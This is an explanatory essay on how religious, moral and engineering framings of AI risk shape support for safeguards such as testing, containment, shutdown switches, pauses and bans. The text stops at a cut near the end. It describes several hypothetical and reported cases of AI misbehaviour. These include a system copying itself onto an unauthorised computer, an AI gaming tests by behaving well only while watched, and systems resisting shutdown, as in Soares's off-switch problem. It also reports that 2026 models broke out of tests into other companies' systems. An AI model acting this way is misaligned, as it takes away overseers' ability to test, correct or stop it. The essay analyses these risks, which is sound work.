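# AI risk as a vengeful god or an engineering hazard, and how the framing affects which safeguards people accept

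## What are the religious, moral and engineering ways of describing AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems will do serious harm because people misuse them, or because they break down or act against their operators' wishes. The greatest worries concern superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all mental tasks. Engineers, clergy, politicians and philosophers argue about these dangers, often in vocabularies that have little in common.

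Imagine a company whose newest system plans and writes software better than anyone on its staff. In a trial, the system copies part of itself onto a computer it had no permission to use. One commentator writes that the company has created a god, which nobody can contain. Another objects that building the system would have been wrong even if the trial had gone perfectly. The company's safety engineer reports that an old account had more permissions than it needed, that the system found it in 3 of 200 runs, and that the team will close the account and repeat the trial.

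These people could agree on every detail of what happened, but the engineer will focus almost entirely on the old account until the team closes it, while someone who believes the company has made a god will hardly care about it.

A framing is a way of describing something that makes some of its features stand out and suggests how to judge it. The religious framing describes advanced AI in terms of gods, demons, idols, prophecy or the end of the world. The moral framing treats building or using some AI as right or wrong in itself, whatever the results. The engineering framing treats AI as a source of failures that people can trace to their causes and make less likely.

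Religious speakers do not always use the religious framing. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching), Pope Leo XIV titled one passage on AI "A valuable tool that requires vigilance", a heading that would also suit a safety manual. The engineering framing does not imply that the danger is small, since an engineer who inspects a bridge may conclude that nobody should drive over it.

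The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and notes what each one emphasizes to policymakers. Describing AI as a supernatural entity, whether god or demon, suggests a force beyond human understanding or control. Describing it as a tool raises questions of reliability and engineering, and describing it as a product brings in product safety rules. Describing it as a source of catastrophic risk raises the questions of alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers or users intend) and whether to pause or halt progress, so a quite technical description can lead to a drastic remedy. These pairings are one scholar's reading of the policy debate, not a measurement of how audiences respond.

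### Three claims inside the religious framing

Religious language about AI tends to mix three claims that need separate answers. The first is that the machine would have godlike power and people would have almost no ability to direct, correct or stop it. The second is that its makers are doing something forbidden, which could be true even if the machine turned out to be feeble. The third is that fear of AI is a kind of faith. Critics usually make this claim as an accusation, but it could be true of everyone who fears AI without making the machine any safer.

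People do separate these ways of describing AI risk in practice. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Ethics* (2022), a speech for a Catholic Day, describes the Way of the Future church, whose founder, Levandowski, proposed that technically skilled people build an AI deity and then worship it. His plan accepts AI's godlike power without treating that power as forbidden. The same speech gives two reasons why a superintelligence might get rid of humanity: to punish shameful behavior, or as a logical precaution because people might want to pull the plug. The first reason requires a vengeful god, but the second requires only a machine with a goal and an off switch.

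At least until recently, the American public's comparisons of AI to a god have been linked more with trust than with dread. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a sample matched to the US population for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10% of the answers described a tool and about 1% (141 people) a god. The god answers scored as warm on an automatic measure of language, and people who gave them tended to trust AI more and be more willing to use it. This is a correlation, and the respondents had the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 in mind, not a superintelligence. Still, it is a reason to be wary of assuming that people who call AI a god are afraid of it.

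### Six measures, and what counts as adequate

Arguments about what to do come back again and again to six measures:

- Testing before release: specialists spend weeks trying to get a new model to help them attack a power grid, and the company holds the model back until they fail.
- Containment with a means of shutdown: the company runs the model on machines with no internet connection, and someone on duty can cut the power.
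- Training in good values: developers reward the model during training for honesty and for accepting correction, in the hope of achieving alignment.
- Resilience of society: hospitals keep offline backups and paper procedures, so that they can go on treating patients through a cyberattack run by AI.
- A pause: governments agree that nobody will train a more powerful system for two years.
- A ban: the law forbids anyone to build superintelligence, with no end date.

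The religious, moral and engineering ways of describing AI risk do not divide people by religion. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, points out that the pope was talking about a pause long before the commotion of September 2026. Many people with no religion talk about one too.

None of the six removes all danger (somebody may break even a ban). Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. From here on, safeguards are "adequate" if the person judging them is willing to accept the residual risk. Suppose testing and containment together reduce the chance of a disaster to 1 in 10,000 a year. Two people can agree on that figure and still disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate, because one thinks the system's benefits justify that risk and the other doesn't. They can also disagree because one doubts the figure. A person who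 thinks it wrong to build the system at all may have no interest in the figure.

### Pure framing and emphasis framing

Writers often claim that the choice of words decides how people respond to AI. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) holds that metaphors for generative AI systems shape whether people "fear them unnecessarily or fail to guard against their risks". Whether this causal claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as a change of words.

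A pure framing effect comes from changing the wording while keeping the facts the same. The standard example is from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), in which students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Program B also saves 200 people on average, so the choice depends on one's attitude to risk. In this group, 72% preferred the certain option and 28% the gamble.

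Another group of 155 people read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under one program, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400, yet support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points.

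The effect is real but smaller than those figures suggest. Gaines (2025) reviews later attempts to reproduce it in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*. Thirty-six research teams reran the problem and found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. Gaines tested a COVID-19 version on 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 and found a gap of about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year did find the effect.

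The example may also not be a pure test of framing, because "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, whereas the gamble spells out both of its outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains*, traced part of the effect to this mismatch. In a 2026 repeat with 1,697 people, an effect remained even among those who read complete descriptions of both options.

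A less famous example in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper is more relevant to safeguards. They report an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when told it was effective in half of cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains with identical symptoms, though the remaining risk was 10% either way. If the same holds for AI, a safeguard that "blocks every escape over the network" will look better than one that "halves the chance of escape", even when both phrases describe the same equipment.

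An emphasis effect differs because the description also changes which facts people hear. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of families who lose their homes. A politician can talk about the children's right to safe housing or about the cost of emergency shelters. Both may be true, but the audience learns something different from each. Brugman and a colleague reviewed experiments on political communication and found that about nine in ten of the frames tested were emphasis frames. Brugman also classifies metaphors as emphasis frames, so calling AI a god or a machine is an emphasis frame unless someone takes care to keep everything else equal.

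Metaphors can shift opinion. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on policies modeled on public health. Both groups preferred law and order, but the "virus" group did so by a smaller margin. In a broad review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) judge that framing is powerful but that its effects are not inevitable.

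Suppose an experimenter has one group read about a godlike AI that nobody can stop, and another read about a complex machine with a tested off switch. If the first group then rates off switches as useless, they are drawing a sensible conclusion from being told that nobody can stop the AI. The result would not show that religious words make people despair of safeguards. In a proper test of the words, both groups would read that the switch had worked in, say, 98 of 100 trials, and only the name for the system would differ.

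Even that test would not fully isolate the effect of wording. Brugman notes that logically equivalent wordings can still carry information, since a speaker's choice between them hints at what the speaker thinks. A reader may reasonably take the word "god" as a sign that the writer expects the switch to fail next time. Any claim that framing changed a judgement about AI needs the same check, which is whether the two audiences had the same facts.

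### How people who work with AI frame it

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examined how people discuss AI outside the laboratory, where they encounter the wording and the facts together. The study analyzed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, published between 2018 and 2024, using software that groups words by the other words they appear with. The resulting topics guided 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023 (44 people in all, since 13 took part twice). The participants were recruited through LinkedIn and all spoke English. The study was exploratory and makes no strong claims about what effects frames have, but it describes the arguments people make and groups them into three main debates.

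The debate over method contrasts top-down AI, which experts build by writing rules, with bottom-up AI, which learns from data. People who favor learning from data stress how quickly new abilities emerge. Their opponents associate this approach with bias and with systems that nobody can properly evaluate.

The debate over mind is about whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. One participant called "coworker" a marketing ploy and said that "to me, it's still a tool", while another was willing to call a chatbot "an early proto-entity". A god would be further along this scale than a coworker. In an interview with a salesperson, though, the word was used for a "God bot", a bank's all-purpose assistant that could not handle the message "My laptop is broken".

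The moral debate is about whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Participants tended to stress either the moral benefits or the moral risks, and seldom weighed them together. Much of this is not moral framing in the strict sense given above. Someone who wants to slow down because of biased systems or concentrated power is worried about results, and better results might change their mind. Strong language did not always help the cautious side. One participant reported that on hearing "catastrophic" or other big-sounding words, "I switch off completely".

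Anthis and colleagues also asked who is responsible when AI does harm, and professionals used these frames in their answers. Some said responsibility was spread so thinly through layers of software built on other software that no one was fully accountable. Others, including several developers, blamed the developers because only they know how the system works. The most common answer was to blame the data. On this view, the system is a neutral instrument, only as biased as its inputs, so the fault lies with the inputs. An engineer could respond by repairing the data, but this view also serves as an excuse. Manish, a developer in the study, warned against this, saying that developers "can't blindly close our eyes" and pass the blame along.

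Other participants blamed the user. One argued that the same methods can track dissidents for a government or count whales, and have no moral component of their own. Another, Paul, who had sat on the AI ethics committee of a large international organization, argued that a machine doing as it was told cannot be "an agent of evil", and that the blame belongs to the person who gave the order. Paul said that other committee members were frustrated that they could not make the AI a moral agent, that they were unwilling to propose any standard, and that the committee finished without one.

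## What follows for safety if advanced AI is pictured as a god?

The picture of advanced AI as a god comes from several sources, most of which are more optimistic than the phrase "vengeful god" suggests.

### Where the picture comes from

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compares popular science writing about robots with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The early writers felt alienated from the present world, longed for a heavenly new one and expected to live there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people grow frustrated with the limits of their bodies and copy their minds into machines, where they can live forever because their minds can be backed up any number of times. For a 2010 book with the same main title, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life.

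In this story, machines take over the cosmos, and the ending is happy because the machines contain people's minds. Some people no longer expect a happy ending. Thelot, writing for the Social Science Research Council in 2026, describes optimists who expect superintelligence to bring an era of abundance and "doomers" who expect it to bring disaster.

The picture of AI as a god also comes from everyday talk about the software that ranks posts and hands out jobs. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) searched Twitter for that phrase, found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. The largest group, 54 tweets, gave no particular reason for feeling blessed. Another 33 were about luck in gig work, 31 were about the success of the writer's own posts or videos, and 19 were about good recommendations. Only 15 were openly religious, 7 were negative,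 3 referred to science fiction, and the remaining 19 fitted two types. Interest peaked in March 2018, when a Twitter vice president quoted a Lyft driver who was having a good day.

A search for "cursed by the algorithm" over the same period found 7 tweets. The sample is tiny and many of the tweets were jokes, but the result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that Americans who compared AI to a god tended to trust it.

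Singler uses the tweets to answer a question from another scholar, Randall Reed, "how do we move a god?" The answers include money, luck, prayer, virtue and selling your soul, though some people thought it couldn't be done. An engineer at Lyft wouldn't think of any of these, because they could quickly change the algorithm. The engineer maintains the same software that the driver sees as a god, so "godlike" can describe a person's position in relation to a system without describing the system itself. One of the main disagreements about superintelligence is whether anybody would be in the engineer's position.

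Singler told Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that new AI gods fall into existing religious templates even when their followers claim a new revelation. This is a reason for caution about any particular trait people attribute to a superintelligence. The expectation that it will enjoy flattery or hold grudges, for example, may come from beliefs about older gods rather than from anything known about machines.

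In 2015, Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, a California church that pictured AI as a god. It taught that acknowledging the AI's divinity would help people and machines live together in harmony, so worship served as a sort of safety measure. Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its funds of about $170,000 to a civil rights organization. He reopened it in 2023 and claimed that a couple of thousand people were interested.

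### Vengeance and indifference

A vengeful AI would harm people to punish them, while an indifferent AI would do so because its goal did not take them into account.

The clearest example of AI as a vengeful god is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment named after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because the argument supposedly endangers anyone who hears it. A user called Roko posted it in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, the argument starts from a puzzle in decision theory in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

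But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you and will choose whatever you choose. Then the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, so you should cooperate, even though your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" that takes such correlations into account. Roko placed the two players at different points in time:

1. A benevolent superintelligence would want people to build it as soon as possible.
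2. It could not change the past, but people in the past could try to predict what it would do.
3. If they predicted that it would punish everyone who knew about the danger of human extinction and didn't give all their spare income to prevent it, they would have a reason to give.
4. An AI that used something like Yudkowsky's theory would therefore commit itself to carrying out the punishment.
5. It would single out people who had thought about this argument, since they were best placed to predict its reasoning.

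Most readers promptly rejected this. By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or they haven't, so torturing them would use resources for no gain. Timeless decision theory weakens that objection, but it requires each player to know in great detail how the other reasons. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth knows enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to be. It would also be better for an AI if people believed the threat but the AI never carried it out. Yudkowsky also denied that an AI that tortures people could count as benevolent.

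The most common objection to the basilisk argument, according to *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, is that if you never give in to blackmail, nobody has a reason to try it on you. The post suggests an exception when the AI suspects that it is in a simulation and will itself suffer if it doesn't punish people. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* also reports a consensus against the argument but finds the reasons for that consensus inconclusive. Neither post makes the argument much more convincing, because it still requires people to predict in detail how an AI that nobody has built would reason.

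Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous. Much of that fame rests on a mistake about what Roko wanted. Bensinger (2015) points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI of this kind. When another user remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob to the developers' gates, Roko replied "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Later retellings kept Roko's premise that the AI, if built, would punish those who didn't help, but concluded that people should appease it by helping to build it.

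In the usual argument for catastrophe, an AI harms people because doing so helps it reach a goal, not because it wants to punish them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained the argument in a lecture at Stanford in October 2024. A very capable system pursuing nearly any goal would benefit from having resources and freedom of action, and from not being switched off. If its goal leaves out human welfare, people are an obstacle because they might try to shut it down, and they are also made of atoms it could use for something else. Carlsmith uses the standard example of an AI that wants to maximize paperclips. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, whom Singler quotes, prefers the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which caused trouble unintentionally by doing as it was told.

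Carlsmith also explains why indifference is more natural to expect. Of all the ways to arrange the matter in a room, a few are good, a few are terrible, and most are random. Cruelty requires goals as specific as kindness does. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, and one obvious gap is that developers don't pick a system's goals at random. The argument better supports the claim that a system would be indifferent if its training failed than the claim that training will fail.

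If an AI is vengeful, what people do now affects how it will treat them, and obedience might protect them somewhat. An indifferent AI doesn't want anyone's obedience, except perhaps as a means to something else. It also holds no grudges, so engineers who try and fail to shut it down are in no more danger than people who did nothing.

### Is alignment the problem of God's love?

Waldman (2023), in *Alignment is the problem of God's love*, argues that people have been working on alignment for centuries under another name. The idea of alignment presupposes that AI will become much more capable than people and have a will of its own, and we couldn't tell such a being from a god. Alignment therefore means bringing about a just and loving god, and people have never agreed on how such a god should behave. They disagree about whether it should let us do things that will harm us, whether it should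 sacrifice a few people to save many, and how it should weigh a mother against a fetus, or living humans against the trillions it could simulate. Waldman concludes that the problem has no solution, even with more research, and that anyone who believes in such AI should probably oppose the technology outright.

The argument is right that no experiment will settle these questions, but that doesn't show alignment is impossible. People who disagree about abortion and free will nearly all agree that a god that kills everyone is a bad one. Carlsmith remarks that a great many philosophical views "don't like being killed". Aligning a system with what its makers or users intend doesn't require humanity to agree about anything, although it leaves open whose intentions should count.

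The makers of a model also have far more power to shape and test it than worshippers have with a god. Worshippers didn't design their god, and if they think it is too harsh, they can pray or reinterpret scripture. A model's makers choose what it learns from and which behavior to reward, run it thousands of times in invented situations, and train it again if they dislike the results.

Waldman could reply that training a model is very different from designing it. Developers reward behavior, and training may produce goals that nobody chose or understands. Once a system is powerful enough to resist retraining, its makers are in much the same position as worshippers. This reply has some force, but it shifts the argument to a factual question that theology can't help answer, namely whether developers can find and fix bad goals while the system is still weak enough to correct.

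It also matters whether great power has to come with a will of its own. Mitchell Howe, a futurist whom Singler quotes, described an imagined superintelligence called the Sysop that would run almost everything and still "serve and take orders from mortals". Howe's description contains no contradiction, though it doesn't show that anyone could build such a system.

Waldman's conclusion may depend on the assumption that people couldn't correct a superintelligence after turning it on, rather than on their disagreement about values. People have never agreed on how a government should behave, but they set up governments anyway, partly because they can remove one that turns out badly. A god whose values are slightly wrong is frightening because nobody can remove it. People could live with a good deal of disagreement about what a superintelligence should do if they could correct it later. Without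 that ability, opposing it would make sense even if everyone had the same values.

Waldman's case is stronger against people who think a caring AI would be enough. Conitzer, in a chapter for *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines humans whose purpose is to look after ants. They spear an anteater with deep satisfaction. When the ants later start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know what to do, or whether they need to do anything. They keep supporting the remaining ants as before and aren't especially troubled. A superintelligence could be devoted to people in this way and still let them down.

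### Deep atheism

A believer who trusts God can feel safe without being in control. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), describes the opposite attitude, which he finds in much of the writing about AI risk, especially Yudkowsky's. Ordinary atheists deny that a perfect being made the world. Deep atheists also distrust nature, which killed the dinosaurs regardless of their suffering, and intelligence itself. On their view, intelligence helps an agent get what it wants but doesn't improve what it wants. Making a chess program better at chess, for example, will never lead it to give up the game to help the poor.

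The deep atheist can therefore expect AI to have something like a god's power and still see no reason to expect a god's goodness. Developers who want a system to have good values will have to put them there and check that they have succeeded. Carlsmith told the Stanford students that keeping AI from killing everyone is fundamentally a technical problem of how to build AI systems and predict their behavior.

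Some philosophers would object that a clever enough mind will discover moral truths, as it will mathematical ones. Carlsmith answers that a system could know what is right and not care, like the demons of Christian tradition, who know about God and rebel anyway. Temperament may also strongly influence which view people take. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, observes that personal tragedies and encounters with nature's brutality can change a person's attitude to the universe, often through instinct rather than scientific belief. Carlsmith accepts that strong evidence can justify trust, so even a deep atheist should be open to evidence from tests of a particular model.

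Deep atheism has its own dangers. If a small difference in values is enough to make a superintelligence's future worthless, then your best friend's values may be nearly as threatening as the paperclip maximizer's, and the only safe course is to take control yourself. Carlsmith finds this alarming and recommends old norms such as tolerance, property rights and leaving the neighbors alone. But he also warns that gentleness can be dangerous, citing Timothy Treadwell, an activist who treated grizzly bears gently and was eaten by one.

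### The six measures

Taken literally, the picture of AI as a god makes most of the six measures look useless. An all-knowing AI would recognize a test and behave well until it was over. An all-powerful one would escape any container, no matter who was on duty at the switch. The hospital's paper procedures would keep patients alive through a cyberattack but wouldn't protect them from an all-powerful AI. A two-year pause would only delay its arrival. Adding more safeguards wouldn't help much if a single adversary could defeat them all.

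If advanced AI is pictured as a god, training it in good values can look either sufficient, because a loving god would need no other safeguard, or hopeless, because the god was never going to care what its makers wanted. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives a reason to doubt that such training would be sufficient even if it worked. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create, and that much alignment work brings that power closer. An AI that obeyed its owner could still do great harm if the owner used it maliciously or carelessly.

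Most of these verdicts depend on whether the AI had earlier, weaker versions, which people can easily overlook when they picture it as a god. An AI system will have had many, unlike the God of the Bible. Even the Turing Church, a transhumanist group that Singler studied, speaks of a god that emerges from intelligent life and acquires its powers gradually. While a system is still weak, testers can catch it misbehaving and engineers can contain and retrain it, and a pause gives them more time to do so. Someone who expects AI to become godlike could reasonably put more effort into these measures than anyone else, provided they are taken early enough.

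The remaining safeguard is a ban, which looks sufficient for as long as it holds. But picturing advanced AI as a god only implies that nobody could stop it once it existed, and people can draw different conclusions from that. Someone who thinks governments can prevent anyone from building it will want a ban, as Roko wanted people to avoid building the basilisk. Someone who thinks it is coming anyway and will favor those who supported it has a reason to submit early. If it is coming anyway and doesn't care about anyone, there may be nothing to do but enjoy the time that is left. Someone who expects the god to be good may want it sooner. According to Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026), the investor Peter Thiel has given lectures that present the Antichrist as a force blocking the road to a transhumanist heaven on earth. On that account, people calling for a ban could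 be serving the Antichrist.

### Whom the language serves

O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, mainly criticizes the belief that godlike AI is inevitable. O'Sullivan thinks it is no accident that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it. If AI is about to become a god, its makers seem to be humanity's indispensable guardians, and asking about their profits or regulators seems petty. People also stop discussing the warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already dictates. O'Sullivan uses the phrase "the manufacture of inevitability" for the way people repeat a prediction until investors and governments act on it, which helps make it come true.

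Davis (2021) similarly complained in *Whose Singularity?* that optimists and pessimists both tend to treat AI as divine, as if it were evolving independently of human agendas. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, applies the charge even to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence at all. He thinks predictions of doom serve the same interests as promises of utopia.

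One reply is that a claim can be useful to the people who make it and still be true. A locksmith who warns you about burglars hopes to sell you a lock, but burglars do exist. Carlsmith similarly argues that a claim about AI risk isn't false just because someone could use it to justify bad behavior. The companies' interest is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't share it, but it isn't evidence of how capable AI will become.

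The language may also be more sincere than O'Sullivan allows. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the company might end up owning everything of value that the universe will ever produce. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) comments that this sounds like a flourish for investors, but that people who work on alignment sincerely believe it. O'Sullivan's own history also suggests sincerity, since it traces the idea of superintelligence to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, who had no AI company to promote.

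O'Sullivan doesn't want people to ignore the risk. The essay's remedies include requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, which someone terrified of superintelligence would also want. The objection is strongest against the word "inevitable". The claim that AI could kill everyone is a reason to stop developing it, and companies benefit from that claim only if people also believe that nobody can stop. The heads of those companies are among the few people who could stop development, so when they call superintelligence inevitable, they are partly describing what they plan to do.

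## What does an engineer count as safe enough, and does that standard fit AI?

Before a new airliner can carry paying passengers, its maker has to persuade a regulator that it is safe enough. Both sides know roughly what that means because the regulator has published a numerical standard. Civil aviation is therefore a useful example of how engineers judge safety, and a good case for testing whether their method carries over to AI.

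### How aviation reaches a verdict

On many airliners, hydraulic pressure moves the surfaces that steer the aircraft. An engineer judging whether this is safe enough works through steps like these (the failure rate in step 3 is invented):

1. Identify the hazard: the pilots could lose all hydraulic power, and with it control of the aircraft.
2. Judge the severity: most people aboard would probably die, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would class the failure as catastrophic.
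3. Estimate the likelihood: records of similar parts suggest that a hydraulic system fails once in 10,000 flight hours.
4. Add layers of protection: the designers install three systems, any one of which can steer the aircraft. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours.
5. Compare the residual risk with a stated tolerance: FAA guidance allows a catastrophic failure a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.
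6. Monitor and revise: airlines report failures in service, and engineers change the design if parts fail more often than they assumed.

The billion comes from rough reasoning. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they set a limit of one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit among them, which gave each failure a limit of one in a billion hours.

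This standard still leaves some risk. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours. If all hundred possible failures were as likely as the standard allows, about nine of those aircraft would crash because of system failures.

The estimates can also be badly wrong. In 1989, part of a DC-10's tail engine burst over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. The accident killed 112 of the 296 people aboard. The manufacturer then added a device to stop hydraulic fluid from draining from a severed line.

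For software, aviation regulators ask for evidence of how developers wrote and checked the code instead of setting a failure rate. A pump wears out at a measurable rate, but a programming error is either there or not, and it shows up whenever the right conditions occur. For the most critical software, developers have to trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. Nobody can do this for a modern AI model, because its behavior comes mostly from billions of numbers adjusted during training, not from lines that somebody wrote.

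### The turbojet comparison

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks AI will become safe much as aircraft did. In May 2024 the head of a safety team left OpenAI and warned that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that this was like demanding, in 1925, a way to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed. Once it did, engineers made it reliable through decades of small improvements.

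Regulators gave twin-engine airliners more freedom as evidence of their engines' reliability accumulated. American airliners with only two engines once had to stay within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case one engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes, and a few years later 180, for aircraft whose engines had a good enough record. The standard for 180 minutes is about one engine shutdown in 50,000 hours. Collecting this evidence led to few deaths, because an aircraft that loses one engine can usually land on the other.

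LeCun still held much the same view in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take conceptual breakthroughs and not just larger language models. He says AI will be a tool for a long time. Even when AI systems are better at research than we are, he says, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor is a doctoral student's boss, except that the student should eventually become independent.

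LeCun's remark assumes control without explaining how to get it, because a boss is someone whose instructions other people follow. His view of the timing has also become harder to defend. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. LeCun could answer that mathematics is unusually easy for AI because a computer can check the proofs, but even so, the present no longer looks much like 1925.

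A more serious objection is that aviation engineers learned much of what they know from fatal accidents. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until it split, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. They concluded that metal fatigue had torn the cabins apart.

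Aviation engineers still learn from accidents. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after a faulty sensor caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

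After each of these accidents, investigators could study what had happened and others could build better aircraft. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate. LeCun's comparison works only if AI fails in smaller ways first and people act on what they learn. AI did fail in smaller ways in 2026, when models broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. OpenAI called its own case a "warning shot".

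### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to expect that people will have time to learn. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing a new AI method from developing products that use it, and both from the much slower process of adopting those products. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rebuild their plants and reorganize the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

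Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from what people allow it to do. The usual story about the paperclip maximizer depends on somebody having put it in charge of a great deal. They reply that a system that took instructions so literally would have failed at many smaller jobs first, so nobody would have given it that much control.

This is also why they prefer resilience to restrictions on who may have powerful AI. Restrictions have to work everywhere, and once a model or the knowledge of how to build one leaks out, a society that relied on them has no other defense. Restrictions also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a failure at any of them would matter more. Training the model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough either, because the model often lacks the information to identify them. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may be for marketing or for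 the start of a fraud. Spam filters and bank checks at the other end can catch the fraud whichever model wrote the email.

The argument about email is good however capable AI becomes, but the argument about slow adoption depends on AI's capabilities and is weakest when applied to AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but OpenAI's staff use new models in their daily work before the public can. According to 日本時事新聞, these unreleased models can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. If AI becomes dangerous mainly by speeding up AI research, it only has to spread through a handful of companies that are eager to use it.

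Narayanan and Kapoor have since mostly clarified their position rather than revised it. In a follow-up that September, they said "normal" didn't mean unimportant or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes explosive AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI able to replace people in nearly every job would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about whether to expect it soon.

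### When the first attempt has to work

An engineer can also conclude that nobody should build the machine. Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave most of the reasons in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk at Google. He dismisses the idea that AI will rebel or develop a human desire for power. Like Herzfeld, he uses the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, but he treats the broom as a program.

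Suppose the broom's program gives a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and picks the actions with the highest expected score. The expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. If that probability is 99.9%, another bucket of water might raise it to 99.95%, in case there is a leak. The gain is tiny, but the score includes no penalty for flooding the room, so the broom keeps fetching water even though it can never score more than 1.

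A capable enough broom would also try to avoid being switched off, for the reason Carlsmith gives. Soares wants a system that its operators can switch between working and suspending itself, that has no incentive to influence which they choose, and that has an incentive to keep its ordinary work from damaging the switch.

Designers can adjust the scores so that the system expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. The system then has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to keep it working. Soares explains that such a system behaves as if the probability of anyone pressing the button were zero, so it would approve an update that deleted the button as useless code. As of 2017, nobody had found a way to meet all three conditions.

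In the 2026 interview, LeCun says he wants future AI to take a desired state of the world and search for actions that will bring it about, which is roughly how the broom works. He and Soares picture similar machines but disagree about how many chances people will get to correct one.

Soares compares aligning a superintelligence to three kinds of difficult engineering:

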